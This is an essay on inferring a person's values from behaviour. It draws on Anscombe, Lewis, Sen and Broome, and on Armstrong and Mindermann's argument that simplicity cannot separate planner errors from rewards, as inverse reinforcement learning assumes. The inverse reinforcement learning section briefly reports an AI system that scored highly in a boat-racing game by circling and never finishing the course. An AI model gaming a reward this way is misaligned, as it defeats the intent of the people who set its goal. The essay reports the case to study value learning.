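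The same problem affects attempts to use description length to separate an agent's goals from its planning errors.

One might choose the language on scientific grounds. If a utility function is a claim about the mind, the relevant length could be how much genetic or neural machinery it takes to build a motive. A desire for one's child to be well might then be very short, as the commenter who called it a "quick hack" suspected, even if it takes many words to describe. Finding out how short would require studying brains and their evolution, not just comparing the lengths of two equations.

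## Absurd desires that fit the behaviour: limits on what may be valued

"He wants a saucer of mud" is a short description of a motive, and in most languages it would be shorter than a description of gratitude. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe used the example in *Intention* (1957) to discuss desires we can't make sense of. If a man asks for a saucer of mud and explains that he has a seedling to pot, or that he likes the smell, we understand him. If he sees nothing good in having it and wants it anyway, we begin to doubt that "wants" is the right word.

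*On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes Anscombe's view that someone who wants a thing must see it "under the aspect of some good". On this view, someone who wants a saucer of mud may be wrong about the mud, perhaps because he thinks it cures warts, but the good he thinks it has must really be "one of the many forms of good", as health is. *The Saucer of mud, The Kudzu vine and the uxorious cheetah* (2005) treats this as a version of the scholastic maxim that whatever we desire, we desire as good in some way.

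Decision theory places no such restriction on what an agent may value. A utility function can assign any number to a saucer of mud, and a desire for the mud, combined with suitable beliefs, can explain almost any behaviour.

### Swapping beliefs and desires together

Suppose a woman puts the kettle on. Here are two accounts of why:

| | Ordinary account | Bizarre account |
|---|---|---|
| What she wants | A cup of tea, worth 10 to her | A saucer of mud on a distant planet, worth 10 to her |
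| What she believes | The kettle has a 90% chance of giving her tea | Using the kettle has a 90% chance of putting the mud there |
| Expected utility of using the kettle | 9 | 9 |
| Expected utility of sitting still | 0 | 0 |

The mud has to be far away, because if she expected it in the kitchen, she would find only tea there and presumably change her mind.

The philosopher David Lewis gave a general method for such swaps in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He represents a person's beliefs by a probability for each possible world (a complete way things might be) and her basic values by a number for each world. This interpretation of her fits if, whatever evidence she receives, she does what has the highest expected utility. Lewis calls two worlds equivalent if she has the same evidence and behaves the same way in both. We can swap the probabilities and values of equivalent worlds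 as often as we like, and the interpretation will still fit just as well.

A father who buys life insurance will never see how his children fare after his death. Worlds where they thrive then can therefore be equivalent, for him, to worlds where they suffer. Exchanging them turns a loving father into a malevolent one:

| | Loving father | Malevolent father |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the children's thriving after his death | 100 | 0 |
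| Value of their suffering after his death | 0 | 100 |
| Chance that they thrive if he buys the policy | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that they thrive if he doesn't | 40% | 60% |
| Expected utility of buying, less 10 for the premium | 80 | 80 |
| Expected utility of not buying | 40 | 40 |

More evidence won't separate the loving father from the malevolent one. After reading that the insurer's payments have helped other families, the loving father might raise his estimate of the chance that his children thrive to 95 per cent. The malevolent one would raise his estimate of the chance that they suffer to 95 per cent, since he takes other families' good luck as a sign of his own family's misery. Asking the father what he wants won't help either, because his answers are also behaviour, and the swap leaves the expected utility of every possible answer unchanged.

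The malevolent father is very odd, because he cherishes his children while he can see them and wants them to suffer as soon as he can't. But this interpretation fits every choice he makes, and it reverses the sign of *w*, the weight he puts on his children's later welfare. The same reversal is possible for an anonymous gift if the giver never learns what became of it. Such a gift may show that he wasn't hoping for repayment, but his choice alone can't show that he wanted the stranger to gain.

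### What an interpreter may attribute

Lewis had already proposed a way to exclude interpretations like these. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), he imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how Karl would move in other circumstances, and has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis wants to know how the physical facts determine the mental ones, not how anyone could discover them in practice.

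Two of Lewis's six principles do most to restrict beliefs and desires. The Rationalization Principle requires beliefs and desires that give Karl good reasons for what he does, which Lewis would spell out as maximising expected utility. The malevolent father satisfies this principle. The Principle of Charity requires the interpreter to represent Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to, making allowance for the life he has led. In its more careful version, Karl and the interpreter must share approximately the same method of learning from evidence and the same "basic intrinsic values". Differences in their evidence should then account for most differences in what they believe, and differences in belief for most differences in what they want. Lewis says "approximately" because training also affects people's values. For example, Karl may or may not have learned to like raw eel.

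The malevolent father fails both parts of this test. He draws the opposite conclusions from those that other families' experience supports, and he has a basic desire for his children's misery that nothing in his life explains.

Economists such as Stigler and Becker also treated tastes as much the same in everyone, but as a rule for doing economics, whereas Lewis thought his principles were part of the meaning of words like "belief" and "desire". Elliott (2023) explains in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis took these words to get their meaning from our everyday understanding of people, which assumes that people mostly make sense. On this view, an interpretation that makes Karl gratuitously absurd is false, not just improbable, because the states it attributes to him wouldn't count as his beliefs and desires.

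Elliott stresses that Lewis required only rough rationality and gave priority to fit with behaviour. The limits on content mainly help choose between interpretations that fit equally well. They concern which things someone can want for their own sake, which hypotheses he finds plausible before seeing evidence, and which properties his beliefs and desires can be about. In a 1994 essay that Elliott quotes, Lewis accepted that tastes differ but added that "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible".

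Lewis also wrote that if two interpretations both satisfied every constraint perfectly, this would prove only that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. He labelled this a "Credo", and it is a statement of faith rather than an argument. He did allow for indeterminacy where no interpretation is perfect and several compromises are equally good, and suggested the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example.

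### Why a longer list of values can win

The more reasonable interpretation can be the one with more terms. Suppose the woman with the kettle also telephones her sister and insures her life for her children's benefit. An ordinary account gives her three terminal values: tea, talking to her sister and her children's welfare. The bizarre account gives her only one, the number of saucers of mud on the distant planet, along with the belief that the planet gains 10 saucers when she drinks tea, 50 when she talks to her sister and 1,000 if her children thrive. If, in the ordinary account, she values the three things at 10, 50 and 1,000, the two accounts predict the same choices in every situation, as long as she never learns anything about the planet.

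Taken literally, SilasBarta's maxim against unnecessary terminal values favours the explanation that she desires mud. He could fairly object that the strange beliefs it gives her should count too, since that explanation only moves the list from her desires to her beliefs. Sober and Wilson made the same objection to hedonists, although a desire to feel good is far less strange than a desire for distant mud.

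Counting beliefs as well helps, but the total still depends on which words we have, as a description length does. Lewis points out, in discussing laws of nature, that anyone free to invent words can reduce any theory to a single axiom. If we define "F" to apply to everything in worlds where the theory is true and to nothing in any other world, the theory becomes "everything is F". In the same way, we could invent a word for the woman's particular mixture of tea, conversation and thriving children, and say that she has only one terminal value.

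Lewis's remedy for laws is to compare theories only when we state them in terms of perfectly natural properties. These are the properties physics tries to discover, such as charge, and things that share them really resemble each other. Other properties are less natural, and Lewis holds that the more natural a property is, the more "eligible" it is to be what someone's beliefs and desires are about.

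His example compares two desires. One is for a long life. The other is for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life lasting an even number of weeks. For a woman who knows that she was born on a Tuesday, the two desires recommend the same choices. An interpreter should attribute the plain one to her. It is also shorter to state in English, but it would still be the better interpretation if English had a single short word for the Monday desire.

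### How much naturalness explains

On what Drobňák (2017) calls the standard interpretation of Lewis, a possible meaning is more natural the shorter its definition in terms of fundamental properties. Eligibility would then be another kind of description length, in a language fixed by physics. This would avoid the problem of invented words, but it gives strange results for desires. A definition of "my child is well" in terms of particles would be enormously long, while a definition of "has a mass of one kilogram" would be very short, yet parents care about the first and hardly anyone cares about the second for its own sake.

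The standard interpretation also says that a word means the most natural property that roughly fits how people use it. Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *Against Magnetism* (2013) that there is no evidence Lewis held this view, and that Lewis's account of language gives good reasons to reject it. In a later reply to critics, *Lewis on magnetism*, Schwarz complains that the view has no role for the conventions that Lewis thought gave words their meaning.

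Weatherson's *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* (2013) takes a middle position, although he includes his own earlier work among the defences of the standard one. He thinks naturalness matters to meaning only because it matters to rationality. Naturalness affects which beliefs are reasonable, and so which interpretations are charitable. That affects what people think, and therefore what their words mean.

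Weatherson also argues that "natural" has two senses, one concerned with reasonable belief and the other with physics, and that only the first matters to interpretation. His example for the first is "grue", a property invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In Weatherson's version, grue things are green, except for any that nobody in the conversation could have come across, which might be blue. Every emerald that anyone has seen is both green and grue, but it is reasonable to conclude that the rest are green and unreasonable to conclude that they are grue. Green is therefore natural in the first sense, even though colours play no great part in the laws of physics. Being an electron is very natural in the physicist's sense, but Weatherson doubts that we could reasonably generalise from one electron to the next without knowing that it is.

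Weatherson's reading is easier to apply to desires. Naturalness in the physicist's sense can exclude the desire about Mondays, but not the cases of the mud and the malevolent father, since mud is no less natural a kind than honour, and suffering no less natural than thriving. To exclude those, an interpreter has to judge what it would be reasonable to want. Elliott similarly considers naturalness only one factor among several, and mostly a distraction from the rest of Lewis's theory.

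The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes the view of some philosophers that there is no such thing as naturalness, and that people who call some properties more natural are projecting human concerns onto the world. If that is right, an interpreter who prefers natural contents just prefers contents like her own. Lewis's 1974 principle is already close to this view. He imagines someone protesting that what Karl ought to desire is only our opinion, and replies, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

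### Redescribing the outcomes

An analyst who can describe outcomes however he likes can explain strange choices without attributing any strange desire in advance. Another of Sen's dinner guests declines the last apple in the basket and has nothing, though she would have taken an apple if there had been two. If the only outcomes are "an apple" and "nothing", her choices are inconsistent. If the description also includes whether she is being greedy, they fit a consistent ranking: an apple with another left for someone else, then nothing, then greedily taking the last one.

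Sen (1993) concludes in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. The guest's two choices look inconsistent until we know that she dislikes being greedy.

But the analyst can use the same move to rescue any choices. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome describes Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, rather stay at home than visit Rome, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. His preferences form a cycle, so no utility function over the three holidays fits them. Now include the rejected alternative in each outcome:

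| Maurice's options | What he takes (utility 1) | What he rejects (utility 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome, having turned down mountaineering | Mountaineering, having turned down Rome |
| Home or Rome | Home, having turned down Rome | Rome, having turned down home |
| Mountaineering or home | Mountaineering, having turned down home | Home, having turned down mountaineering |

There are now six outcomes, and each appears in only one choice, so Maurice couldn't contradict himself whatever he chose. According to Mamou, Broome concluded that the rule against cyclic preferences constrains nobody unless we add another requirement of rationality. Thoma's condition is that descriptions include any perceived feature that would change the choice. This doesn't seem to help, because which alternative Maurice turned down is such a feature.

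Broome allows us to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him, and home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering. If it is rational to mind being a coward, staying at home after turning down mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome, and Maurice is consistent. If it is not rational to prefer one way of staying at home to the other, he should be indifferent between them, and his cyclic preferences are inconsistent. Likewise, we may distinguish taking the last apple from taking one of two, because it is rational to prefer not to be greedy. But if a guest refuses apples whenever the basket contains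 a prime number of them, we may not defend his choices by treating those outcomes as different, because it is not rational to care whether the number is prime.

The objection is that this brings evaluation into a theory of preference. Many decision theorists hold that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable, a position that Mamou calls moderate Humeanism. Under Broome's limit, we can't test for coherence until we have decided which preferences are rational. Mamou defends the Humeans by arguing that decision theory starts from a description that already includes whatever matters to the agent, and provides no test of whether that description is legitimate. If prime numbers really matter to the guest, they belong in the description.

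This is a good defence for someone who is deciding what to do and knows what matters to her. It is less helpful to an observer, who sees the guest refuse two apples, three apples and five, and has to decide whether she cares about prime numbers or is choosing at random. Sen would presumably allow the observer to ask her, and her answer would be evidence about her values whether or not anyone approved of them. Broome's limit is stricter, because the guest could sincerely say that she hates prime numbers and the distinction could still fail to be rational.

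### A partner's life and a predictor's cent

These criteria are non-behavioural, meaning they are grounds for choosing between accounts other than fit to observed choices. In the earlier cases, they give very different results from a count of terminal values. Suppose a suspect stays silent because his accomplice would otherwise face execution. Wanting a friend to live is highly intelligible, so it passes Anscombe's test. An interpreter who follows Lewis should presume that the suspect has this desire, since most interpreters care about their own friends. An account on which the suspect wants nothing for his friend therefore needs special support. Evidence can override this presumption. It doesn't show that Shafir and Tversky's students cared about the strangers they played with, because the students' choices fit that account badly.

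The Principle of Charity cannot refute psychological egoism either. It requires us to interpret Karl as having basic values roughly like ours, and the egoist believes that ours are selfish. If the egoist is right, we should interpret Karl as selfish too.

Wanting Omega to have a cent looks more like wanting the saucer of mud. A superbeing has no obvious use for a cent, and a bare desire that it should have one is hard to understand. The desire to repay someone who saved your life takes longer to state but is easy to understand. On this criterion, SilasBarta's brief Theory 1a does badly and the more elaborate version with gratitude does well, the opposite of what we would expect from counting terms.

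Broome's limit gives a similar result. We may treat "Omega, which rescued me, has the cent it required" and "a predictor that never helped me has a cent" as different outcomes if gratitude makes it rational to prefer the first. It is harder to justify treating "I burnt a cent because Omega's policy required it" as a special outcome, since nobody gains from the burning and it isn't clear that anyone is owed it. A functional decision theorist wouldn't need that outcome, because she would burn the cent as a result of how she decides, and she could agree that a burnt cent is worth nothing to anyone.

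Whether to explain the payment by gratitude or by an unusual decision rule still depends on what the interpreter considers rational. Lewis preferred causal decision theory, which gives a selfish survivor no good reason to pay. An interpreter who accepts that theory and the Rationalization Principle should therefore look for something else the survivor wants. If the interpreter accepts functional decision theory instead, the payment can be rational without adding anything to the survivor's desires.

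## Inferring values when the agent may be irrational: the limits of simplicity

An interpreter who follows Lewis looks for beliefs and desires that make Karl's behaviour roughly rational. But people make mistakes, many of them systematic. If a man who says he wants to lose weight eats cake every afternoon, he may want the cake more than he wants to be thin, or he may be bad at acting on what he wants. We can't infer his values from his behaviour without some view of how well he acts on them.

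Computer scientists meet this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what people want from what they do. They hope to use it to give AI systems goals that match people's own, because goals that programmers write by hand can go wrong. For example, an AI system playing a boat-racing game learned to get a high score by going round in circles, and never finished the course. Most of these methods assume that people choose the best option, or usually do, with random slips. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what we can infer if we drop that assumption and rely on simplicity instead. They concluded that simplicity isn't enough to work out what people want.

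### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann explain a person's behaviour with two components. The reward gives a number to each action in each situation, and plays the part of a utility function. The planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including the person's decision rule, beliefs and biases. The behaviour itself is a policy, which specifies an action for every situation the person could face. If *p* is the planner, *R* the reward and *π* the policy, then

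*p(R) = π*

and the pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the policy.

In one theory, the hitchhiker pays out of gratitude. He has an ordinary causal planner and a reward that includes repaying his rescuer. In the rival Theory 1b, his reward covers only his own money, and his planner considers what the rescue depended on.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows a person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. Researchers already knew of two reasons why behaviour might not determine a reward. The first is harmless, because it concerns only the choice of scale and zero point. The second is that we may have seen the person in too few environments, which we can fix by watching her in more. But if we don't know the planner, her reward can remain uncertain even when we know what she would do in every situation.

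Their Theorem 1 shows that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof takes one line, because we can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the policy. The theorem also shows that if a planner can produce the policy at all, it does so from some reward. Behaviour therefore rules out some planners but no rewards.

This matters to anyone who has to act on the person's behalf. Suppose an assistant must choose one of two options for her, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. If he picks the first, it may be worth −1 and the other 1, leaving her 2 worse off than if he had picked the other. If he tosses a coin, her expected loss in the worst case is 1, and no other method guarantees less. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of this, which Armstrong and Mindermann apply to unknown planners. For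 any policy the assistant follows, there is a reward function under which the expected loss is at least half that of the worst possible mistake.

### Three degenerate pairs

Theorem 1 isn't surprising, since it allows planners of any kind. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't exclude the silly ones. Their counterexamples are three "degenerate" planner-reward pairs, which anyone can construct from any policy.

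Consider a survivor who faces only two situations. In one, Omega has rescued him and asks for a cent. In the other, Nomega, which has never rescued anybody, asks for a cent. He can pay or refuse in each, and his policy is to pay Omega and refuse Nomega.

| Pair | Reward for paying / refusing Omega | Reward for paying / refusing Nomega | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Pays Omega and refuses Nomega, whatever the reward |
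| Greedy planner, reward for following the policy | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| The greedy pair with both signs reversed | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

All three pairs produce the survivor's policy, but they would guide an assistant who wanted to give him what he values very differently. With the zero reward, it wouldn't matter what the assistant did. With the reward for following the policy, the assistant would do what the survivor already does, including any mistakes. With the signs reversed, the assistant would refuse Omega and pay Nomega.

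The survivor in the first pair has no terminal values. If we took SilasBarta's maxim against unnecessary terminal values literally, we would have to prefer this explanation to both of his theories. His Theory 1b leaves the survivor with one terminal value, and a planner that accounts for all of the survivor's behavior makes even that one unnecessary. Perplexed wanted to keep decision theory simple and put the explanation into utilities. Taken literally, that position would likewise favor the second pair, whose decision rule could hardly be simpler but whose utility function just lists what the survivor does.

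So we can't measure only the reward's complexity or only the planner's. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This would exclude all three pairs, but we could then mix them. For example, the planner might always pay Omega, whatever the reward, and be greedy with Nomega.

### Why these pairs are short

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the degenerate pairs do well even when we add the two complexities together and prefer the pair with the shortest total description.

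Their proof starts with any pair that is compatible with the policy. Running its planner on its reward gives the policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair:

- For the indifferent pair, output this policy whatever the reward, and set the reward to zero.
- For the greedy pair, set the reward to 1 for the policy's action and 0 for any other, and choose the action with the highest reward.
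- For the reversed pair, put a minus sign in front of both parts of the greedy pair.

Suppose these instructions never take more than 200 bits and the shortest compatible pair takes a million. Each degenerate pair then takes at most 1,000,200 bits.

The figures, like any description length, depend on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, meaning one in which the extra instructions are short. This is a modest requirement, because the instructions need little more than a loop that finds the largest number in a list.

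The same argument proves that reversing the signs of any pair of planner and reward function, including the correct one, makes little difference to its length. For example, a mother who loves her children and is fairly good at getting what she wants behaves exactly like a mother who hates her children and reliably does whatever least satisfies her hatred. Lewis's malevolent father also behaves like a loving father, but he does so by reasoning well from strange beliefs, whereas the hateful mother can have ordinary beliefs and a strange planner.

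Penalising slow programs doesn't help much. The indifferent planner takes no longer than the policy itself. The greedy planner is slower because it works out what the policy recommends once for every action it considers, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a shortcut that makes it nearly as fast.

However, a pair that is nearly as short as another can still be much less probable. Under a prior based on description length, two minus signs that add ten bits make the hateful mother about a thousand times less probable than the loving one. (In a language that describes everyone as minimising a loss function, the loving mother might be the one who needs the minus signs.) A degenerate pair 200 bits longer than the correct pair would have negligible probability. The proofs therefore leave room for simplicity to pick out the correct pair, provided that pair is the shortest or close to it. Armstrong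 and Mindermann believe it isn't, but they argue for this without proving it.

### The length of the intended pair

We would like to find a pair that agrees with human judgement about what someone wants and where she goes wrong. Nobody can write down such a pair, so nobody can measure its length. Armstrong and Mindermann give three reasons to think it is long.

Human biases are complicated. In experiments by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. To describe this "anchoring" bias properly, a planner must specify how strong it is for each person and product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

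They also argue that the intended pair contains information that isn't in the policy. Suppose a woman would pay $20 for a box of chocolates after thinking of a high number and $12 after thinking of a low one. Her policy includes both facts, but we can't tell from it whether the chocolates are worth $20 to her, $12, or something in between. People disagree about such questions. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles was rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Anyone who writes down a particular pair has to settle many such questions, and each answer adds to the pair's length.

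Their last reason is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour and haven't found one. They regard this as evidence but not proof.

According to the NIPS reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), the gap in the proof was more serious in an earlier draft. One reviewer called the point about simplicity "novel and important" but objected that the draft assumed the intended pair was complex even for someone who knew the policy. The reply convinced the reviewer, who raised the paper's score. The final version states, as a conjecture, that the intended pair is longer than the simplest ones.

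### Whether the same argument would defeat physics

Daniel Kokotajlo thought the argument proved too much. Physicists explain events by combining laws of nature with initial conditions, much as Armstrong and Mindermann explain behaviour by combining a planner with a reward. Physics also allows degenerate explanations. We could say that there were no initial conditions and that the only law is that exactly these events happen, or we could treat the whole history of the world as an initial condition and have laws that do nothing.

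Both are at most slightly longer than the shortest combination of laws and conditions, for the same reason as before. The true laws are also complicated, they contain information that a list of events doesn't, and physicists have been looking for them for centuries and still haven't found them all. Most people nevertheless think simplicity is a good guide to the laws of nature, and Kokotajlo doubted that this argument would change their minds.

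He also pointed out that a degenerate pair has to contain a description of the policy. For the survivor with two situations, we can list "pay, refuse" in two bits, and no account of gratitude will be shorter. But suppose a policy covers a million situations with two actions each. Listing the actions one by one would take a million bits. If the intended planner and reward take 10,000 bits and generate the whole policy, they may be the shortest way to describe it. The shortest degenerate pair would then contain the intended pair and might take 10,200 bits.

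This reply seriously weakens the argument from extra information, because an explanation can contain more information than what it explains and still be the shortest description of it. For example, "the squares of the first million whole numbers" is far shorter than the list it describes, yet it also specifies how someone produced the list, which the list alone does not.

Armstrong answered that we can compute from the intended pair both what the person does and how far each action falls short of what would be best for her. The pair must therefore be at least as long as the shortest program that produces both. He compared this to two compressed files that unpack to the same picture, one of which also unpacks to a second, complicated picture. That file has to be bigger unless the second picture can easily be derived from the first. Nobody has found an easy way to derive people's biases from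 their behaviour, which Armstrong took as evidence that there isn't one.

Kokotajlo thought this assumed the conclusion. If the intended pair is the shortest way to generate the behaviour, including the biases adds no length. He seems to be right that Armstrong's argument can't exclude this. Whether it is true depends on how people produce their behaviour, and it would be surprising if the shortest accurate program for a human being divided neatly into a planner and a reward. Kokotajlo himself expected a better theory of the brain to have many components, and people to disagree about which of them to count as values. If so, the intended pair is probably longer than the shortest program, but because of how brains work rather than any general fact about information.

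Armstrong also replied that it would take only two bits to exclude the three degenerate pairs, but that slightly less degenerate ones would take their place. By the time we had excluded all of those, we would have specified the intended pair by hand. He added that Kokotajlo's reply doesn't remove the problem of reversed signs. Kokotajlo answered that we can also reverse and re-reverse parts of a scientific theory, and that nobody considers this a problem for Occam's razor.

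### Predictions and counterfactuals

Another objection to the comparison with physics is that physicists mostly want predictions, and the degenerate laws make the same predictions as the real ones. Likewise, a degenerate pair is enough if we only want to predict a person's behaviour, but we need the right pair to help her.

In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity says it should move. No observation could favour general relativity over this theory, which does no practical harm because an engineer who believes in the angels will build the same satellites. But when two rewards predict the same behaviour, an AI system that tries to satisfy one may act quite differently from a system that tries to satisfy the other.

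The discussion of Armstrong's post gives the example of a woman who drinks coffee every morning. She may want it, or she may wish she didn't drink it but be unable to wake up otherwise. If she wants it, we should bring her coffee, but if she wishes she didn't drink it, we should help her drink less. Similarly, people who avoid heroin would probably seek more if they tried it. This behavior is compatible with not wanting heroin and then becoming addicted, but also with wanting it all along without knowing, in which case avoiding it is a mistake. Almost everybody would choose the first account, but the behavior alone doesn't rule out the second.

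Kokotajlo replied that science is about more than prediction. For example, we might want to know whether anyone would have launched a nuclear missile if the launch codes had appeared on the internet. To answer this, a scientist changes the initial conditions, keeps the laws and works out what follows. If the only law is that the actual events happen, changing the conditions makes no difference, so publishing the codes looks safe. Scientists therefore need the right division between laws and conditions, as well as accurate predictions.

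Scientists can check how they separate laws from initial conditions by setting up different initial conditions and seeing whether the same laws apply each time. We can't easily check how we separate a person's planner from her reward, because we would have to give the same planner one reward after another. As one commenter on Kokotajlo's argument observed, we see only one policy and never see the reward. We can come fairly close by giving people goals. If we ask a woman to win a game of chess, we can learn something about how she plans from her blunders, but only if she wants to win. A father playing chess with his small daughter may not want to.

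### The donor who may not care about the poor

Kokotajlo gave an example in which people do seem to use simplicity to infer values. A man gives to charity, but he doesn't give much, he gives conspicuously, and he gives to charities that achieve little. Here are two explanations:

- He wants the poor to be better off, and a list of exceptions explains why he gives so little, so publicly and so ineffectively.
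- He wants other people, and himself, to believe that he wants the poor to be better off.

Kokotajlo supposes that both explanations fit the man's behavior equally well and that the second is much simpler. If we therefore conclude that the man doesn't really care about the poor, we are using something like Occam's razor to infer his preferences.

The choice between these explanations depends on what else we know. Suppose it takes 10 bits to state a desire to help the poor, 15 to state a desire to be thought generous, and 8 to state each exception. The first explanation, with its three exceptions, takes 34 bits and the second takes 15, so the second is about 500,000 times as probable before we consider the evidence.

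But the man's planner also has to account for the rest of his life. Perhaps he saves too little for retirement, and buys shares on a friend's recommendation without comparing them with others. Nobody would infer that he doesn't want a comfortable old age. We already need to assume that he puts off spending on distant benefits and doesn't check results, so two of the three exceptions add no bits. The first explanation now adds only 18 bits, and the second is only eight times as probable. Here, SilasBarta's rule about assumptions that both sides need helps the other-regarding explanation.

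Further observation might also help, such as seeing whether the man reads a short, reliable report on what his favourite charity achieves. He has a good reason to read it if he wants to help the poor, but a reason not to if he only wants to believe that he helps them. This might be a better test than an anonymous gift, which he may make in order to think well of himself.

Kokotajlo noted that one example couldn't show that simplicity is always sufficient. Both of his explanations attribute to the donor a desire that we understand and mistakes that we have seen people make. Nobody considers the explanation that the donor wants nothing and has a planner that makes him write cheques on certain dates. Simplicity may well be a good way to choose between explanations once we have excluded ones like that, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't exclude them.

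### Writing any agent as a utility maximiser

The greedy pair had already come up in 2010, in the comments on *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*. One commenter doubted that utility functions could usefully describe people, who he thought mostly act to keep their feelings and perceptions within tolerable limits. Another replied that utility functions can describe any agent whose behaviour a computer could calculate. Any model of the agent can be "wrapped" by giving a utility of 1 to the action the model predicts and 0 to every other action. An agent that maximises this utility behaves exactly like the original, and its description is hardly any longer than the original's.

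The sceptic asked how this would represent somebody who is confused and looks for more information or invents a new option before deciding. If the utility calculation has to include all of that, he said, the function "isn't actually compressing anything". He compared it to a new file format that takes a few more bytes than the old one to store the same information and has no advantages.

They were both right. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof supports the claim about length, since the wrapped function is the reward function they use, which rewards following the policy. But the function is short only because it reuses the model it wraps, so it can't make that model any simpler.

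To see the difference, suppose a woman in a dictator game faces 1,000 choices between two divisions of money, and always maximises *x + w·y* with *w* at 0.4. Someone who knows *w* can predict all 1,000 choices before she makes them. The wrapped function gives a 1 to each option she takes, so we can't write it down until we know what she will choose. Another commenter asked whether such a function could measure the utility of various scenarios. It can't do this well, because every action she takes scores 1, whether it turns out very well or is a terrible mistake.

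The commenter who proposed the wrapper valued utility functions as a common framework for comparing different kinds of agent. But the wrapper gives a saint and a miser each a utility of 1 for doing what they do, so comparing their functions only tells us that they behave differently. "She maximises a utility function" rules out no behaviour unless we limit what the function may depend on. The claim that she maximises some function of her own money and the stranger's does rule out some behaviour, as Andreoni and Miller's test of giving showed.

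### Assumptions that narrow down the reward

If we are willing to assume a planner, behaviour can tell us a good deal about the reward. Suppose we know that a survivor follows the logit rule from the public-goods game, with the error parameter *μ* set at 1, and that he pays his rescuer 90 per cent of the time. Paying must then be worth more to him than refusing by

*ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2*

and no other difference fits. If he is twice as prone to error, the difference must be 4.4. If he follows the rule in reverse and usually takes the worse action, it is −2.2. And if he pays nine times out of ten from pure habit, it could be anything.

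Even when we know the planner, some changes to the reward make no difference to behaviour. If we add 5 for entering the kitchen and subtract 5 for leaving it, the two cancel out over any round trip. Joar Skalse and colleagues have worked out which changes leave behaviour the same for several standard planners. Skalse and Alessandro Abate later found that a mild error in the assumed planner can lead to very large errors in the reward we infer.

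Systematic biases are harder to handle than random slips because they don't average out. One approach is to allow a limited range of biases and infer them together with the reward. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman have done this for people who plan only a short way ahead, or who discount the future hyperbolically, so a benefit loses much of its value over the first short delay and less over later ones.

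Suppose the man who wants to lose weight divides the value of a benefit *t* days away by 1 + *t*. Cake gives him 6 units of pleasure when he eats it, and a salad gives him 10 units of satisfaction a day later.

| When he chooses | Value of cake | Value of salad | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five days before the meal | 6 / 6 = 1 | 10 / 7 ≈ 1.4 | Salad |
| At the meal | 6 / 1 = 6 | 10 / 2 = 5 | Cake |

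If we only watched him at mealtimes, we might conclude that he cares more about cake. Once we also know what he orders in advance, we can explain both choices with one reward and one bias. We can also explain them by assuming that he makes no mistakes and his tastes change when he can see the cake. An assistant who accepts the first explanation will keep cake out of the house, and one who accepts the second will buy some. Skalse and Abate have also shown that the behaviour of agents who discount the future in this way generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the best policy for them.

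Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredient a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what someone wants, or about what counts as a mistake, that we can't deduce from observation alone. They compare the problem to Hume's argument that we can't derive an ought from an is. People constantly judge one another's motives and mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Since Theorem 1 applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some normative assumptions. Lewis's Principle of Charity would be one such assumption.

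It isn't clear how many normative assumptions we need. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) considers an optimistic scenario in which a few are enough, because we can label some examples of biases and generalise from them. Another proposal, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first try, starts with a planner that makes only random errors and then adjusts it to fit a person's systematic errors.

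What people say about themselves might also help. One commenter on Kokotajlo's argument suggested that someone who says "if I were more rational, I'd be exercising instead of watching television" seems to be telling us about her reward and her planner separately. Armstrong replied that speaking is behaviour too, so we still have to assume that she is sincere. That is true, but assuming sincerity is a much smaller step than assuming a complete theory of human rationality. If a mother says that she loves her children, and we assume that she is sincere and right about herself, she can't be the one with the signs reversed.

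We might also look at how someone reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one other hand could beat hers, but Bob has been betting very confidently. If she folds, he wins the money, and if she calls, the better hand wins. Alice calls, which is consistent with two rewards that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win a lot, and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand.

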